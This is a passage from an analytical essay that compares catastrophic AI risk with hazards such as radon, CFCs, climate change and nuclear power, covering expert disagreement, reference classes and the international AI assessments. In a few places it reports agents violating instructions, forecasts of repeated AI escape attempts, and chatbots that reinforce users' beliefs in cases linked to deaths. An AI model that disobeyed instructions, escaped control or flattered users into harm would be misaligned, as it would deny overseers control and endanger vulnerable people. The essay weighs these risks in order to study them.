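The opposing view is that research on dread explains why laypeople fear things but has little bearing on specialists' warnings. Clarke and Eddy ask whether Yudkowsky is "a modern-day Cassandra" and compare him with the engineers who warned about the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped quotes their claim that history is full of "catastrophic risk being minimized and ignored", with Chernobyl and the Titanic as examples.

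Nuclear power supplies examples for both sides of the comparison. Many Americans thought reactors were more dangerous than specialists did, while Soviet officials played down the Chernobyl disaster as it was happening.

Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, responds by listing predicted catastrophes that never happened, including Malthus's famines and Y2K. He adds that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but accepts that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Each side chose its examples after learning how they turned out, so neither list shows how often such warnings are correct.

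Clarke and Eddy's criteria for judging warnings do not settle the question either. Bayesian Investor applied them to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, which the book counts among its successes, and arrived at a fairly low priority. Someone who used them to score Yudkowsky's warnings about AI could probably reach whichever verdict they already favoured.

The reply also assumes that AI alarms experts more than the public, which is only partly true. The public worries about AI too, and is more worried than experts are about jobs and AI's overall effect. The specialists who fear extinction disagree with many of their colleagues, and *Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that experts have the same cognitive biases as everyone else.

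### Whether AI belongs to any class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that past cases can be used to estimate the odds of extinction caused by AI. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Scientists can even estimate the risk of an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. For AI, researchers have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

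Forecasts of AI risk vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions also cannot show who is right about very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none occurs. That would happen 37 percent of the time (0.99^100) even if every forecast were correct, so it is only weak evidence that the true chance of each was one in a million.

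*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses several reference classes to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070. The estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in six, so the choice of class largely determines the answer. Freitas-Groff still concludes that concern about AI has a basis other than speculation, and that most of the classes do not make extinction more likely than not.

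Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base costly policies on such numbers. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help governments decide how strict to be.

### Comparing the hazards feature by feature

The table below makes a narrower comparison, showing which features AI shares with each hazard. Its entries simplify cases that changed over time, and AI has two rows because its everyday harms differ from the catastrophe that some specialists fear.

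| Hazard | Who warned first | How specialists divide | Evidence | Has the harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | Specialists | Over the size of the risk | Measured in miners and homes | Yes |
| CFCs | Specialists | Widely at first, little after 1988 | Modelled, then measured | Yes, from about 1980 |
| Climate change | Specialists | Little on the cause | Measured and modelled | Yes |
| Pandemics | Specialists | Over which disease comes next | Past pandemics | Yes, repeatedly |
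| Antimicrobial resistance | Specialists | Over the number of deaths | Estimated from patchy records | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Campaigners and some scientists | Most see low risk | Measured, with accidents modelled | Yes, rarely |
| Chemical waste | Residents | Over the size of the risk | Thin, extrapolated from few sites | Locally, often disputed |
| AI, everyday harms | Researchers and people affected | Over jobs and overall effect | Documented cases | Yes |
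| AI, catastrophe | Pioneers, then mostly outsiders | Very widely | Arguments, tests and expert opinion | No |

The second table covers what people see and feel, and how easily they could avoid the hazard.

| Hazard | Delay and visibility | Outrage | What industry said | Ease of substitution or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | Decades, invisible | Low | Little at stake | Easy |
| CFCs | Decades, invisible | Medium | Unproven, then backed limits | Easy for sprays |
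| Climate change | Decades, hard to notice | Low to medium | Oil companies cast doubt | Hard |
| Pandemics | Sudden, visible | High during outbreaks | No organised denial | Preparation fairly cheap |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Gradual, hidden in records | Low | Little public dispute | Hard |
| Nuclear power | Sudden accidents, invisible radiation | High | Safe | Possible, at a cost |
| Chemical waste | Years, often invisible | High | Risk small | Costly to clean up |
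| AI, everyday harms | Short, partly visible | High | Benefits outweigh harms | Hard to avoid |
| AI, catastrophe | Unknown, perhaps no warning | High | Some developers warn | Hard |

The claim that specialists saw the danger first is only partly true of AI. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trace worry about losing control of AI back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing, but most researchers later dropped the question. An AI researcher recalled in New Scientist's *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that after several waves of hype came to nothing, the field had narrowed its ambitions to specific tasks by 2012. When outsiders raised the concern again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction. Outsiders can be right, but Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted mass famine, was also an outsider to his subject.

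Specialists remain very divided over how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and how people will use it, according to Bengio and colleagues. They agree more on whether the danger deserves attention. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent of the AI experts surveyed thought catastrophic risks should be taken seriously.

The evidence about catastrophe is mostly indirect. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found that scenarios in which people lose control have only "weak plausibility" on current evidence. It recommended that governments treat this finding as a starting point for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's probabilities as summaries of what experts believe, not observed frequencies.

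The lack of a catastrophe so far is not strong evidence against the warning, because many who fear one expect little notice. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that each attempt by an AI to escape will seem less newsworthy than the last until one succeeds. Bengio told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long with AI. A danger that gives no warning would be harder to act on than any of the slow hazards. The forecast is also hard to check, because it fits a calm decade as well as a troubled one.

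AI differs from radon most in outrage. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. As in the Vernon dispute, the people who bear the risk are not the ones who make the decisions.

Giving up AI would also be harder than giving up spray cans. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study counted competition between developers and between states among the most severe risks. A company that stopped developing AI alone would lose ground to its rivals, much as a country that cut its emissions alone would bear the cost while others kept polluting.

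The risk of an AI catastrophe resembles these hazards in who warned about it, but it resembles nuclear power in how people feel about it. The closest match is CFCs in 1974, when the harm was still a forecast and specialists disagreed. But within two years other scientists had tested and confirmed predictions from Rowland and Molina's theory.

For AI, similar evidence would be signs that systems deceive people or disobey instructions. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. This confirms one step in the argument for catastrophe, but leaves open whether disobedience would grow with capability and whether people could correct it. Chemists in 1976, by contrast, could calculate roughly how much ozone a tonne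 of chlorine would destroy.

### Developers who warn about their own product

CFC makers, oil companies and nuclear firms all told the public that their products were safer than critics claimed. In AI, some of the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology. None of the hazards in the tables is quite like this, and many observers find it suspicious. An opinion piece in Undark argues that calling AI a threat to humanity makes it seem powerful and the work of AI scientists seem important, and that "doomsaying is great marketing." It also argues that vague action on extinction would cost the industry far less than dealing with lost jobs, inequality and environmental damage.

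Marketing could explain a one-sentence statement that commits nobody to anything. It explains less well why an employee would resign to speak out, or why a chief executive would offer outside evaluators permanent access to his company. But a company can also gain from expensive measures, because if every developer had to pay for evaluators, the largest could afford it most easily.

DuPont's competitors similarly distrusted its support for limits on CFCs, but CFCs were destroying ozone regardless of what DuPont hoped to sell. A commercial motive is a reason to give a company's statement less weight, but it is not evidence that the statement is false. Warnings from people outside the AI companies, such as Bengio, do not depend on those companies' honesty.

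### Assessments without an agreed estimate

Governments negotiating over the ozone layer and the climate could turn to assessments that most specialists accepted. AI now has two international assessments, but neither is as widely accepted. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. Bengio and colleagues explain that the experts had full control over the content. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This slows the IPCC down but makes the result harder for a government to disown.

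The other assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries. According to The National, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. She summed up one conclusion as "control is not guaranteed". The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear.

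A rule like this tends to produce cautious reports, as critics of the IPCC have said of its sea-level forecasts. It also makes the panel's warning more compatible with the October review than the headlines suggest. Scientists can lack good evidence that people will lose control of AI and still be unable to rule it out.

Neither assessment has produced a shared forecast for AI, as the 1986 assessment did for ozone when it replaced conflicting national estimates. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which describes the disagreement without narrowing it. One reason there is no shared forecast is that atmospheric scientists could run their models on the same emissions, while AI researchers have no comparable model of how more capable AI systems will behave. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI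 wants governments to act* quotes the panel as saying that evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that institutions for independent risk assessment "remain embryonic".

The two assessments are also not fully independent, since Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unconnected groups. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

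### Everyday harms and catastrophe

Everyday harms from AI are already occurring. The UN panel linked chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, accurate or not, to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. It also reported that AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes were circulating more often, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

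Some of these harms resemble chemical waste in that the public worries about them more than experts do. In the Pew surveys that McClain and colleagues report, 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of experts were highly concerned about job losses. For people becoming less connected, the figures were 57 and 37 percent. As in Vernon, people feel that someone else is imposing a change on them for profit. They may also be judging something that AI expertise does not cover, since a conference author knows more than a cashier about machine learning but not necessarily about losing a job.

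Other everyday harms from AI are closer to antimicrobial resistance. The panel described a "gradual erosion of information integrity" that weakens trust and democratic debate. No single false article does much damage, and nobody can count the victims. The psychology of slow hazards suggests that the public would worry about this less than experts do, but Pew's surveys found the two groups about equally concerned about inaccurate information. People may worry about it because they meet false information themselves, whereas few notice a resistant infection.

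Catastrophic AI risk differs from both groups of hazards, and evidence of AI's present harms has little bearing on whether it will cause a catastrophe. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten mocked the idea that AI's present harms make its future dangers less credible, comparing it to saying that because climate change is already causing wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. A commenter quoted in his *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* objected that warming now and warming later are the same process, while today's limited AI may never lead to superintelligence.

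The objection holds for some harms but not others. A biased hiring program is poor evidence that a future system will seize power. An agent that ignores its instructions is better evidence, because loss of control would be the same failure on a larger scale. Alexander's point holds either way, since present harms are no reason to dismiss later ones.

Critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and Pinker similarly complains that exotic scenarios make climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent. The COVID-19 studies of the finite pool of worry only partly support these arguments, since they suggest that people's attention is limited but their worry is not.

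### How a hazard can change family

In 1991 Kasperson suggested that the public might come to see climate change as it saw nuclear war and nuclear power. Like them, climate change suggested vast destruction that nobody could control. It was also new and involuntary, other qualities that Slovic had linked to dread. Some people believed that a dispute among scientists would convince the public that something was badly wrong.

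The opposite happened, because the impression that scientists disagreed gave Americans a reason to worry less. Kasperson's other forecast, that attention might rise in years with extreme weather and fall in quieter ones, was more accurate and roughly describes what happened after 1988. But the public did not come to fear climate change as it had feared nuclear power.

His suggestion is still useful because it allows for changes in public opinion about a hazard. Recombinant DNA and ozone depletion both started as specialists' concerns that the public later shared, although only ozone depletion proved to be a real danger.

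Opinion about AI has also changed. Around 2012, a small group outside the field worried about extinction, while researchers and the public mostly did not. By 2023, hundreds of researchers were warning of it publicly, and in 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Classifying AI by opinion would have put it in a different family of hazards in each of those years, although the arguments for catastrophe had changed much less.

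### How much a resemblance would prove

The two groups of hazards differ in whether experts or the public worry more. Even a close resemblance to one group is weak evidence about the size of a risk, because both include serious hazards and exaggerated ones. In 1976, experts seemed more worried than the public about swine flu, but the alarm proved false. Suppose that 20 percent of hazards are serious, and that 60 percent of serious hazards and 40 percent of minor ones alarm experts before the public. Learning that a hazard alarmed experts first would then raise the chance that it is serious from 20 to only 27 percent.

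Discounting estimates of AI risk for dread would not settle the question either. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent. If fear had inflated that figure tenfold, the corrected estimate would still be one in 200, a risk no regulator would accept for an aircraft.

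Pinker responds to this kind of argument that false alarms can also be catastrophic. He cites the mythical "missile gap" that fed the nuclear arms race, and the invasion of Iraq over weapons that Saddam Hussein was only suspected of developing. In both cases, governments built weapons or used force because of an uncertain threat, so the examples count most against responses such as an AI arms race or an attack on another country's data centres. They count much less against outside testing, which does little harm if the alarm proves false.
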